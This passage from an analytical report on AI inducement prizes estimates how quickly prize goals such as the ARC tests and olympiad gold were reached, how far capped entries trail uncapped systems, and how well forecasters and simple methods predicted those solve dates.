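| Prize's rules, all | 6 of 14 | 76.9 | 0.078 | 0.029 to 0.17 | 8.9 years |
| Prize's rules, opened before 2019 | 4 of 7 | 69.5 | 0.058 | 0.016 to 0.15 | 12 years |
| Prize's rules, opened after 2019 | 2 of 7 | 7.4 | 0.27 | 0.033 to 0.98 | 2.6 years |
| Any rules, all | 12 of 12 | 98.8 | 0.12 | 0.063 to 0.21 | 5.7 years |
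| Any rules, opened before 2019 | 7 of 7 | 94.2 | 0.074 | 0.030 to 0.15 | 9.3 years |
| Any rules, opened after 2019 | 5 of 5 | 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.35 to 2.5 | 8 months |

The rate can exceed 1 because it is the expected number of solutions per year of waiting. At a rate of 1.09, the chance that a given goal is solved within a year is 1 − e^(−1.09), or 66 per cent. For small rates, the rate and the chance are almost equal.

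Counting only the six prizes that paid out would give a rate three times the one found by counting all 14 goals. Those six took 25.9 years in total, for a rate of 0.23 a year and a median wait of three years. For prizes opened after 2019, the rate would be 0.83 a year instead of 0.27.

### How well a constant rate fits

The constant-rate model describes these prizes badly. Of the six goals that entrants reached, five fell within three years, and the other, chess, took 17. The Kaplan–Meier method, which AI Impacts used on conjectures, needs no assumption about the rate. Ten goals were still under observation when the Vesuvius entrants succeeded after 0.8 years, so the estimated share unsolved drops to 9/10. Repeating this at each later solution gives

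9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.47

The share falls below one half at 2.8 years, when the Netflix Prize was won, and then stays at 0.47 until the seventeenth year. The median wait is therefore 2.8 years by this method and 8.9 by the other. The two differ because some goals needed only existing methods and a few years of engineering, while others, such as Go and conversation, needed methods that did not yet exist. Loebner's prize accounts for 29 of the 76.9 years, and leaving it out would raise the rate from 0.078 to 0.125.

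Censoring also biases the estimated rate downward, because some sponsors close a prize just as its goal comes within reach. When ARC Prize announced o3-preview's result in December 2024, it promised to run the Grand Prize until an efficient open-source system scored 85 per cent. It also described the first puzzles as "saturating", and the next contest used harder ones. The record for the first puzzles therefore ends just as a solution within the contest's limits was becoming likely. XPRIZE similarly cancelled its $10 million Archon Genomics prize in 2013 because companies were already cutting the cost of sequencing a genome without it.

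### Before and after 2019

Goals opened after 2019 were solved at about 15 times the rate of earlier ones when solves under any rules are counted, and the intervals for the two rates do not overlap. If only solves under the prizes' rules are counted, the intervals overlap widely, so the later group's higher rate could be due to chance.

Even the larger difference depends on a few choices about what to count. The wait for ARC-AGI-1 starts in June 2024, when the 85 per cent prize opened. But ARC Prize used the same 100 hidden puzzles to decide contests from 2020 onwards. TechTalks (2020) reported that the first of these opened that February with $20,000 in prize money and a three-month limit. Starting the wait in February 2020 makes it 4.8 years instead of 0.5 and cuts the later group's rate from 1.09 to 0.56.

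The table also omits the Vesuvius Challenge's 2024 goal of reading 90 per cent of each of four scrolls, which nobody has reached. Adding the roughly two and a half years it has gone unmet lowers the rate to 0.44, with an interval of 0.14 to 1.0. That interval just touches the one for the earlier group.

The five later solutions are also not independent. General reasoning models from OpenAI or Google were the first to reach four of them, within two years of one another. Those four are closer to one observation than to four, so the intervals are too narrow.

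### Sponsors choose the distance

Sponsors don't choose goals at random, so a faster rate of solving is not by itself good evidence that AI is advancing faster. The time it takes to reach a goal depends on how fast the field is moving and on how far off the goal was when the prize opened, which the sponsor chooses. If sponsors in 2024 picked nearer goals than Fredkin did in 1980, those goals would be reached sooner with no change in the speed of AI progress.

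ARC Prize's three tests allow a partial check, because the same people set them with the same aim of finding tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for current AI. The time from publication until a system first reached the prize's threshold fell from 5.1 years for ARC-AGI-1 to 1.1 years for ARC-AGI-2 and about 0.65 years for ARC-AGI-3. This steep fall is hard to explain by the choice of goals alone. The best model scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, so the organisers had not picked a test that was nearly solved.

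Part of the fall, though, reflects growing attention from large companies, which have a reason to train for a test when they expect to publish their scores. Few of them cared about the puzzles in 2020. By 2026, according to ARC Prize's own history, all four leading laboratories were reporting their ARC scores on their model cards, the documents that describe a new model.

The organisers also design each new test to be hard for current models. They had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, and their early testing suggested that it would be hard for o3-preview. A test designed this way can't be solved immediately, and the sponsor has good reason to replace it soon after it is solved. The solve dates in such a series will therefore show fairly short waits however fast the field is progressing.

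### Thresholds and half a puzzle

Thresholds also add noise to the solve dates. ARC Prize's 85 per cent threshold was based on a human score from a 2021 study of just 40 training puzzles, as Melanie Mitchell pointed out in *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. On average, about 84 per cent of the paid online workers in the study solved each puzzle.

Small changes in the bar would have moved the solve dates considerably. By December 2024 a large combination of capped contest entries could score 81 per cent on ARC-AGI-1's private set. No single entry could have run that combination within the cap, but at 80 per cent the gap between contest methods and o3-preview was much smaller than in the official record. On ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0 per cent in April. The 0.4-point difference is about half a puzzle in a set of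 120, and it accounts for about two months of the recorded time-to-solve.

### Forgotten prizes

Prizes that nobody won tend to go unrecorded. After 10 to 12 hours of searching, AI Impacts (2022) compiled a list of inducement prizes in all fields. The list has eight rows, some of which cover several prizes, and runs from the longitude reward to the X Prizes. Seven prizes had been awarded and 11 were still running. The remaining row, a set of newspaper prizes for early aviators, has the outcome "other". None is listed as having expired without a winner.

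That can't be right for prizes in general, because the AI Impacts list omits several that nobody won. It leaves out the Rockefeller Foundation's $1 million prize for a cheap medical test and two X Prizes: the genomics prize, which was cancelled, and the Google Lunar XPRIZE, which offered $20 million for landing a robot on the Moon and expired in 2018. AI Impacts describes the list as incomplete, and it also omits some successful X Prizes, but these omissions do not cancel out.

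Excluding the mathematical problems, the six awarded prizes on the list lasted a combined 58 years, a solve rate of about 10 per cent a year. Adding the two failed X Prizes, which ran for a combined 18 years without a solution, lowers the rate to 8 per cent. Nobody knows how many smaller failures are missing from the list.

The 14 AI goals are a better sample in this respect, since five of them closed permanently without paying. But they are still the ones that people wrote about, so the list would probably omit a 1990s AI prize that drew three entries and lapsed. If such prizes existed, the rates for the earlier period are too high.

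### Do prizes speed anything up?

A solve date doesn't show whether the goal would have been reached as soon without the prize money. Finding out requires a comparison with similar work that had no prize, and good comparisons are rare. Sigurdson reviewed the field in 2021 and found no rigorous quantitative study of how modern large prizes affect innovation beyond the winning solution.

The best historical evidence comes from English farming. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas studied the yearly competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939, with nearly 2,000 awards and 15,000 entries. They compared the number of patents in each type of machinery with the prizes the society offered, and found that an extra medal was associated with about 8 per cent more patents.

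For part of the period, the society chose prize categories by a fixed rotation, so a prize for ploughs came up whether or not ploughs were advancing. The effect was clearest under that system, which makes it less likely that the society was simply offering prizes in fields that were already active. Medals mattered more than money, and entrants spent about three times as much on development as they could win. The study is convincing evidence that prizes changed what inventors worked on. But patents are only a proxy for useful progress, and makers of Victorian farm machinery sold directly to the farmers who came to the shows.

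In *Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012), Fiona Murray and colleagues studied the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for practical cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. They observed the contest, interviewed people and surveyed the teams, then compared their findings with economic theory, in which a prize is cash in return for a clearly defined result. In practice, the organisers struggled to define the result and spent a great deal of effort on running and judging the contest, and teams valued publicity and reputation as well as the money. The study is good evidence of how a prize works, but it had no control group, so it can't show whether efficient cars arrived any sooner.

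Experiments can measure the effect of prizes on a small scale. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani ran several on TopCoder, a website for programming contests. In one, more than 500 programmers worked on the same problem for ten days, some of them for a chance of cash. The chance of cash increased effort, and so did letting people choose whether to compete. Programmers who preferred competition put in about twice as much work as a comparable group who weren't asked their preference.

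A later experiment of theirs is relevant to the openness rules in AI prizes. Programmers worked on a problem in computational biology, and some could see one another's solutions during the contest while others saw them only at the end. Early sharing led people to improve the best approach so far and try fewer different ones. Entrants followed the same pattern in AI prizes, quickly converging on matrix factorisation in the Netflix Prize and test-time training in the ARC Prize.

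Boudreau and Lakhani, with Nicola Lacetera, also analysed nearly 10,000 past software contests. Adding competitors reduced each person's effort, because each had less chance of winning, but it improved the best result on problems where nobody knew the right approach. This supports large open contests on hard problems, such as the AIMO's with its 4,000 teams. All of this evidence comes from tasks lasting days or weeks, so it may not apply to a goal that takes a decade.

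Sigurdson compared scientists who entered the 2005 DARPA driverless-car race with similar scientists who did not, more than 1,600 people in total, before and after the event. Comparing the changes in the two groups removes any fixed difference between them. Over the next ten years, entrants worked with 31 per cent more co-authors a year, relative to the others, and more often with people from other disciplines. This supports the view that the races' main product was a network of people, but it does not show that driverless cars came earlier.

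### Progress paid for elsewhere

AI prizes seem mostly to record progress that somebody else paid for. For seven of the 12 goals with a known unrestricted date (Go, conversation, pronouns, olympiad gold and the three ARC tests), the first system to succeed was not a prize entry. In chess the winner was an entry, but IBM had paid for it.

That leaves the two DARPA races, the Netflix Prize and the Vesuvius Challenge. Few people outside these contests were working on the same problems. Nobody else was paying for a car to cross the desert or had published 100 million film ratings, and only a handful of people could attempt to read the scrolls until the organisers released their scans. Where companies already had commercial reasons to build a capability, they reached the milestone first.

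Even capped entries owe much to those companies. Frieder's, for example, ran Alibaba's open model on OpenAI's software for coding agents.

ARC Prize's first contest, however, provides a rough before-and-after test. From 2020 to 2023, when purses were small, the best capped score on the private puzzles rose by about 13 points, or fewer than four a year. The contests drew 118 teams in 2022 and about 265 in 2023. In 2024 the organisers offered more than $1 million, 1,430 teams entered, and the score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent in five months. ARC Prize also heard that several large companies had set up internal teams to work on the puzzles.

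The prize probably brought forward small open systems' progress on those puzzles by a year or more, since the speed-up is large and happened in the group the money was aimed at. Better open models explain some of the jump, though, and MindsAI had already found the key method in 2023. There is little sign that the prize brought forward o3-preview, which OpenAI built as a general reasoning model.

Publicity may have had more effect than cash. Papers submitted to ARC Prize rose from 47 in 2024 to 90 in 2025 and 708 in 2026, and very few of their authors can have expected to win money.

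### How far capped entries trail

The gap between the two solve dates has been shrinking, at least where it can be measured.

| Capability | First without a cap | First under the cap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | May 1997 | late 2006, on a desktop computer | 9½ years |
| 43 of 50 olympiad answers | December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3-preview | August 2025 to April 2026 | 8 to 16 months |
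| 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 | April 2026 | by November 2026 | about 6 months |
| 73 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 | July to September 2026 | by November 2026 | 2 to 4 months |

Some rows are stricter than others. No chess prize required a desktop computer, and the mathematics entrants got a much faster GPU halfway through. Both ARC figures are upper limits, because a system within the cap may have been good enough before the contest closed.

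Much of the variation comes down to money. A capped entry must do for the price of the cap what the first solver did at any price, so the lag depends on how far costs have to fall and how quickly they are falling:

lag in years = ln(first solver's cost / cap) / ln(factor by which cost falls each year)

On ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview's expensive run cost about 45,000 times the contest's allowance. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro did slightly better for about 1/390 of the cost. If costs kept falling 390-fold a year, a solution within the allowance would have come 1.8 years after o3-preview's (ln 45,000 / ln 390), in the autumn of 2026. There was no contest on those puzzles by then, but Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, small enough to fit on the old contest's graphics card, scored 87.5 per cent in August 2026.

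The first solver of ARC-AGI-2 was already cheap. GPT-5.5 reached 85 per cent in April at $1.87 a puzzle, while Gemini 3 Deep Think had cost $13.62 a puzzle in February. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists the contest's allowance as $50 for 120 puzzles, or $0.42 each, and about $0.21 each if the puzzles in both hidden sets are counted. The first solver therefore cost between four and nine times the cap. If costs fall at the same rate, the formula predicts a lag of three to four and a half months.

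The actual lag was about six. Companies may change the prices they charge for commercial reasons, and one year's fall is little evidence for estimating a rate. Still, the formula puts the lags in the right order.

The openness rule could explain the extra weeks, since entrants could use a model only after someone had published its weights. The olympiad gold medals isolate that effect, because computing was not capped there and an open model still reached gold four months after the private ones.

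A capped solve date thus marks when a capability can run on one or a few graphics cards and is public enough for anyone to copy. An unrestricted date can come much earlier and matter much less to most people. In December 2024, for example, o3-preview passed the threshold with a run that cost $456,000.

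## Whether prize data have improved forecasts

Forecasters put probabilities on two prize goals before any system reached them: gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the ARC grand prize. Most forecasters were much too sceptical about the Olympiad, while traders on the ARC Prize were close to evenly split. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the solve dates of earlier prizes would have improved these forecasts.

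### Gold at the Olympiad by 2025

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were subject experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3 per cent to the gold-level result that AI systems achieved in July 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent.

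Both groups also underestimated AI on three written tests, though by less. Across all four AI outcomes, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 per cent. General pessimism about technology does not explain this, because both groups' median forecasts for carbon dioxide capture from the air in 2024 were at least 30 times too high.

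Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, had argued about the same goal in November 2021. Christiano (2022) set out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance of an AI winning gold in any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at 8 per cent, and the chance of one solving the hardest problem at 4 per cent. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at at least 16 per cent.

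Christiano had raised his estimate for gold after looking up past problems and medal cutoffs. He reasoned that some years' problems suit machines and that an AI with four attempts might get lucky once. He also noted that there was almost no trend to extrapolate. His reasoning about luck proved more accurate than his estimate, since the two systems that won gold in 2025 solved five easy to medium problems and failed the sixth.

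Christiano's 4 per cent forecast was also harder to settle than it looks. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, the hardest that year by the students' results. But Christiano had specified that problem 3 would count instead if it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and AlphaProof did not solve problem 3.

On Manifold, a play-money betting site, a market on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 opened in 2022. The price soon stood at 58 per cent, but one trader then bet it down to 40. It rose to about 69 per cent after AlphaProof's silver medal in 2024. Shortly before the 2025 exam, traders again thought gold unlikely that year, and the price rose to 93 per cent after OpenAI's announcement. The early price was much closer to the outcome than the tournament's forecasts were, but it is weak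 evidence of what a crowd believed, because one person could move it by 18 points.

The participants also disagreed about what they were predicting. In comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he had meant an AI built before the Olympiad, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky had also objected to the IMO Grand Challenge's requirement that the makers publish their system beforehand. Another forecaster dropped that requirement from a bet with Michael Vassar, described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. Private systems won the medals, so a question with the requirement would have resolved differently from one without it. Christiano accepted that his side had lost.

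### Scoring one forecast

The Brier score, a common measure of a forecast's error, is

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability given to an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The superforecasters' 2.3 per cent for gold therefore scores (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955.

| Forecast of gold by 2025 | Probability | Score, since it happened | Score if it had not |
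|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| Manifold, early 2022 | 40% | 0.360 | 0.160 |

One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, which is better judged by the average score over many questions. Someone who correctly gives a 2.3 per cent chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, and would score 0.955 on that one and almost zero on the others.

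Christiano preferred to score forecasts in bits, with a forecaster gaining one bit for each doubling of the probability given to what happens. Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI winning gold at 16 per cent and Christiano at 8, so Yudkowsky gained one bit on Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. By this measure the superforecasters did much worse than the tournament's experts, by nearly two bits, although their Brier scores differ by only 0.12.

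### The ARC grand prize

At some time in 2025, traders in Manifold's *Before what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?* gave a 46 per cent chance of a win in 2025 or 2026 and a 53 per cent chance of one from 2027 to 2029. Four teams passed 85 per cent in ARC Prize's results of 4 December 2026. If those results settle the question, the 46 per cent forecast has a Brier score of 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50 per cent forecast.

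Two other markets on the same site put the chance of a win by the end of 2026 at 35 and 37 per cent, which would score 0.42 and 0.40. The 11-point spread between nearly identical questions is a sign that few people were trading.

ARC Prize announced in its 2026 rules that the grand prize would go to that year's top score, because it was the last contest on those puzzles. A trader who had correctly predicted that nobody would reach 85 per cent could therefore still have lost a bet on whether someone would "claim" the prize.

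### Researchers and the Millennium problems

Since 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences about when AI will reach a list of milestones. More than 1,000 of them answered in December 2024, and their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations came 21 months after that survey.

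Todd, a writer on AI, had given a 7 per cent chance that a Clay problem would be solved by December 2027. Past solve dates would have given him little reason to change that forecast. The Clay problems had been solved at a rate of 0.64 per cent a year each, which implies a 7 to 9 per cent chance that at least one of the six open problems would be solved within two to two and a half years.

In his article, Todd scores 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months usually took six to 18. In 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

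Todd chose which forecasts to include, but the article counts both his misses and his successes. He was too optimistic about one thing, the revenue of the leading AI companies. He says two mistakes led him to underestimate progress. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, although a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test represents about as much progress as one from 10 to 20.

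Forecasts one year ahead have sometimes been very good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median predictions for 2025 with results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. Forecasts were too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60 per cent against 72.6), and for Cybench, a test of hacking skill (62 against 82). These forecasters were predicting a score on a fixed date and could start from a recent score on the same test. Predicting the date of a first success is harder, because when the threshold is far away, a small error in the estimated pace of progress leads to a large error in the date.

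### Four methods, tried on ARC-AGI-2

The second ARC test is convenient for comparing judgement with mechanical rules because its contest used the same four graphics cards in 2025 and 2026. The task is to predict when a system would reach 85 per cent within the contest's limits. One did so no later than 2 November 2026, when ARC Prize closed submissions. Each method below makes one forecast from figures that were public at the end of 2025 and another from those public in mid-2026.

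Forecasters can calculate a base rate from past solve dates using only a list of prizes that includes the unsolved ones. At the end of 2025, entrants had won five of 13 fixed-threshold AI prizes in about 74 combined years of waiting, a hazard rate of 0.067 a year. At that rate, the median wait for a prize still open is 10.3 years, which gives a median solve date in 2036. Prizes opened since 2019 had one win in 4.8 combined years of waiting, which gives a median date in spring 2029.

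By mid-2026 nobody had won another of these prizes, so the estimated rates fell and the predicted dates moved later, to about the start of 2037 and late 2030. This happened even though entrants were getting closer, because the method uses no information about the goal except that it is still unsolved. The method also gives a full set of probabilities. At the end of 2025 it estimated a 5 per cent chance of a win by November 2026 using all prizes, and 16 per cent using the recent ones. Manifold's traders had put the chance at 35 to 46 per cent.

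**Extending the score curve** requires at least two dated scores and an assumption about the curve's shape. The 2025 winner scored 24.03 per cent on 3 November. If we assume a starting score of 3 per cent in March 2025, based on the score of OpenAI's released o3 model that spring, a straight line through the two points reaches 85 per cent in August 2027. *ARC Prize 2025* reports a higher score of 27.08 per cent for the team Giotto.ai on the contest's scoreboard, and using that score instead moves the date to April 2027.

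An S-shaped curve fits Todd's point about percentages. It assumes that the odds of solving a puzzle, meaning the score divided by the share still unsolved, grow by the same factor in equal periods. Between March and November 2025 the odds rose about tenfold, from 0.031 to 0.316. A score of 85 per cent means odds of 5.67, another 18-fold rise. At the same pace, that would take 276 days, until August 2026. The date is sensitive to the starting score: a start of 1 per cent gives May 2026, and 5 per cent gives late October.

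Six months later the same method gave a much worse forecast. In July 2026 *ARCANA* reported 32.5 per cent under the contest's limits, and Case and Danger's combined system had done about as well. Extending the curve from 24.03 to 32.5 per cent gives a date of 2030, whatever shape the curve is assumed to have. A forecaster watching the live leaderboard may have seen better entries, but the published scores seemed to have levelled off.

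A new generation of open-weight models, and better ways to run them, ended the plateau. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) compared three models in 189 runs under the contest's limits. NVARC's model from 2025, with further training, averaged 33.06 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B reached 44.03, and the larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reached 56.67. Frieder scored about 30 points more with the same larger model, so a great deal depended on how a team compressed, trained and ran it. A forecast extrapolated from the scores of early 2026 would not have accounted for the new models or for how teams used them.

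A forecaster can estimate when a capped system will solve a benchmark by adding a typical lag to the date an uncapped system solved it. The lag has to come from earlier cases in which capped systems caught up with uncapped ones. At the end of 2025 no uncapped system had passed 85 per cent, so a forecaster had to predict that date first. The best verified score had risen from 3 per cent in mid-April 2025 to 54 per cent on 5 December. A straight line through those two scores reaches 85 per cent on 26 April 2026, three days after GPT-5.5 reached it.

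The three-day error owes a good deal to luck. An S-shaped curve fitted to the same scores gives mid-March. The actual scores also did not follow the line. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* had already reached 72.9 per cent by 3 February, and Gemini 3 Deep Think came within half a puzzle of the threshold later that month.

The lag between the unrestricted and capped solutions was harder to estimate. In chess it was nine and a half years. In olympiad mathematics, capped systems had taken at least eight months and possibly had not caught up yet. A guess of one year would have put the capped solution in April 2027. In mid-2026 the unrestricted date was known and the estimate of the olympiad lag had narrowed to between eight and 16 months, which put the capped solution between December 2026 and August 2027. The true lag was about six months. Lags have been shrinking,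 so an average of past lags tends to be too long.

A trend in general capability or computing power can help forecast a prize only if it can be converted into scores on the prize's own test. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate. Most forecasters expected the length at 80 per cent success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, Todd reports, and it did so in April. That suggested AI was progressing faster than forecast, but nobody has a formula for converting hours into ARC scores. Growth in computing power doesn't help either when the contest's hardware is fixed.

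The falling cost of a given result is a more useful trend. The Decoder reported in late December 2025 that Poetiq had solved 75 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for under $8 each. ARC Prize put the winning contest entry at $0.20 a puzzle, 40 times less. If costs kept falling 390-fold a year, as they had on the first ARC test, closing that gap would take

ln 40 / ln 390 = 0.62 years

which ends in early August 2026. That is the date for a score of 75 per cent, so 85 would come somewhat later. In mid-2026 the calculation could start from GPT-5.5, which had reached the threshold at $1.87 a puzzle, and it gives early September.

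The weak point is the assumed rate at which costs fall. If they fell only tenfold a year, the two dates would be summer 2027 and April 2027. The starting system matters too. Gemini 3 Deep Think cost $13.62 a puzzle in February 2026. Starting from its near miss gives the end of October, which is almost exactly right, but a forecaster in June had no good reason to start there.

| Method | Date predicted at the end of 2025 | Date predicted in mid-2026 |
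|---|---|---|
| Base rate, all prizes | 2036 | 2037 |
| Base rate, prizes opened since 2019 | spring 2029 | late 2030 |
| Score curve, straight line | August 2027 | July 2030 |
| Score curve, S-shaped | August 2026 | May 2030 |
| Unrestricted date plus one year | April 2027 | April 2027 |
| Falling cost, 390-fold a year | August 2026 | September 2026 |
| **What happened** | **by 2 November 2026** | **by 2 November 2026** |

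One case is not enough to rank the methods. The cost method came closest overall, but changing its rate moves the answer by as much as a year. The S-shaped curve did as well as the cost method in one column but missed by more than three years in the other. Netflix's scoreboard had also supported forecasts ranging from a few months to never. The true date is only an upper limit, and anyone who picks methods after the result is known will tend to pick settings that work.

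Even so, the backtest suggests why the methods went wrong. The base rate and the capped score curve, which relied entirely on the prize's own record or on other prizes, were slowest to reflect developments outside the contests. Forecasts from the two methods that used uncapped systems changed little between the dates, because the uncapped scores and prices already contained the most important information.

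### Nobody has run the larger test

The Forecasting Research Institute, Epoch AI and Todd have recently scored forecasters in detail, but there seems to be no published study from 2025 or later that feeds time-to-solve data into forecasts and checks whether they improve. *Forecasting AI Progress*, from the forecasting site Metaculus, describes a $50,000 tournament held from December 2020 to May 2023. It was meant to produce a large set of AI forecasts over many time-frames, to help answer the broader question of how accuracy changes with how far ahead people forecast. But questions running past the end of the tournament did not affect anyone's ranking or prize money, so participants had little reason to work hard on the long-range forecasts that matter most here.

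The closest evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of forecasters with simple rules. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that always predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. The comparison used 38 questions, many of them about rare events or slow-moving quantities such as renewable energy, which suit simple rules. On the AI questions, "no change" would have been a poor forecast.

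For each past prize, a proper test would hide everything that happened after a chosen date and have each forecasting method give the probability of a win within one, two and five years. It would then average each method's Brier scores. With only six wins, these averages would probably not distinguish a good method from a lucky one.

### Are prize questions worth forecasting?

The main argument for forecasting questions based on prizes is that people can agree on the answer. A sponsor writes the threshold down in advance, keeps the test problems hidden and announces a result on a known date. Vaguer questions cause trouble even for careful forecasters. On the same page as the ARC market, Manifold's traders gave a 23 per cent chance of AGI before July 2026 and a 17 per cent chance of AGI before 2027. If AGI means the same thing in both questions, the chance of reaching it by the later date cannot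 be lower. The ARC prices were at least consistent, rising from 5 per cent for a win before 2026 to 81 per cent for one before 2030.

Hidden tests also keep the noise in scores small. Nguyen and Trinh found that scores from repeated runs of an identical entry had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. Variation of that size could decide a near miss, but it could not explain the difference between 24 and 91 per cent.

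A precise forecasting question can still measure the wrong thing. Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* separated results that would generate excitement from results that would reveal something new. Afterwards, Epoch AI put the gold medals in the first group. Whether an AI would win gold was easy to settle, but a gold medal turned out to be a poor measure of AI's progress in mathematics.

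A change in definition can do similar damage. For the first ARC test, two people attempted all the private puzzles and scored 97 and 98 per cent. For the second, the organisers reported that humans could solve 100 per cent, which meant that at least two testers solved each puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that between two and ten people attempted each one, so perhaps nobody would have solved them all. The answer to a question about when AI will "match humans" on ARC-AGI-2 would depend on which of these measures the question's author had in mind.

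The prize would give a clear result, but Christiano had to judge for himself how much it should change his forecast, and he did so in writing beforehand. An AI gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 per cent to perhaps 40. He added that he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

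Forecasters can also set more than one threshold. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) sets two tasks in each of five areas, including mathematics. Its author gave AI an 80 per cent chance of completing the easier task by the end of the year and a 20 per cent chance of completing the harder one. AI can reach a single prize threshold early because the sponsor set it too low, but if it completes the harder task in most areas, the forecaster has probably underestimated the pace.
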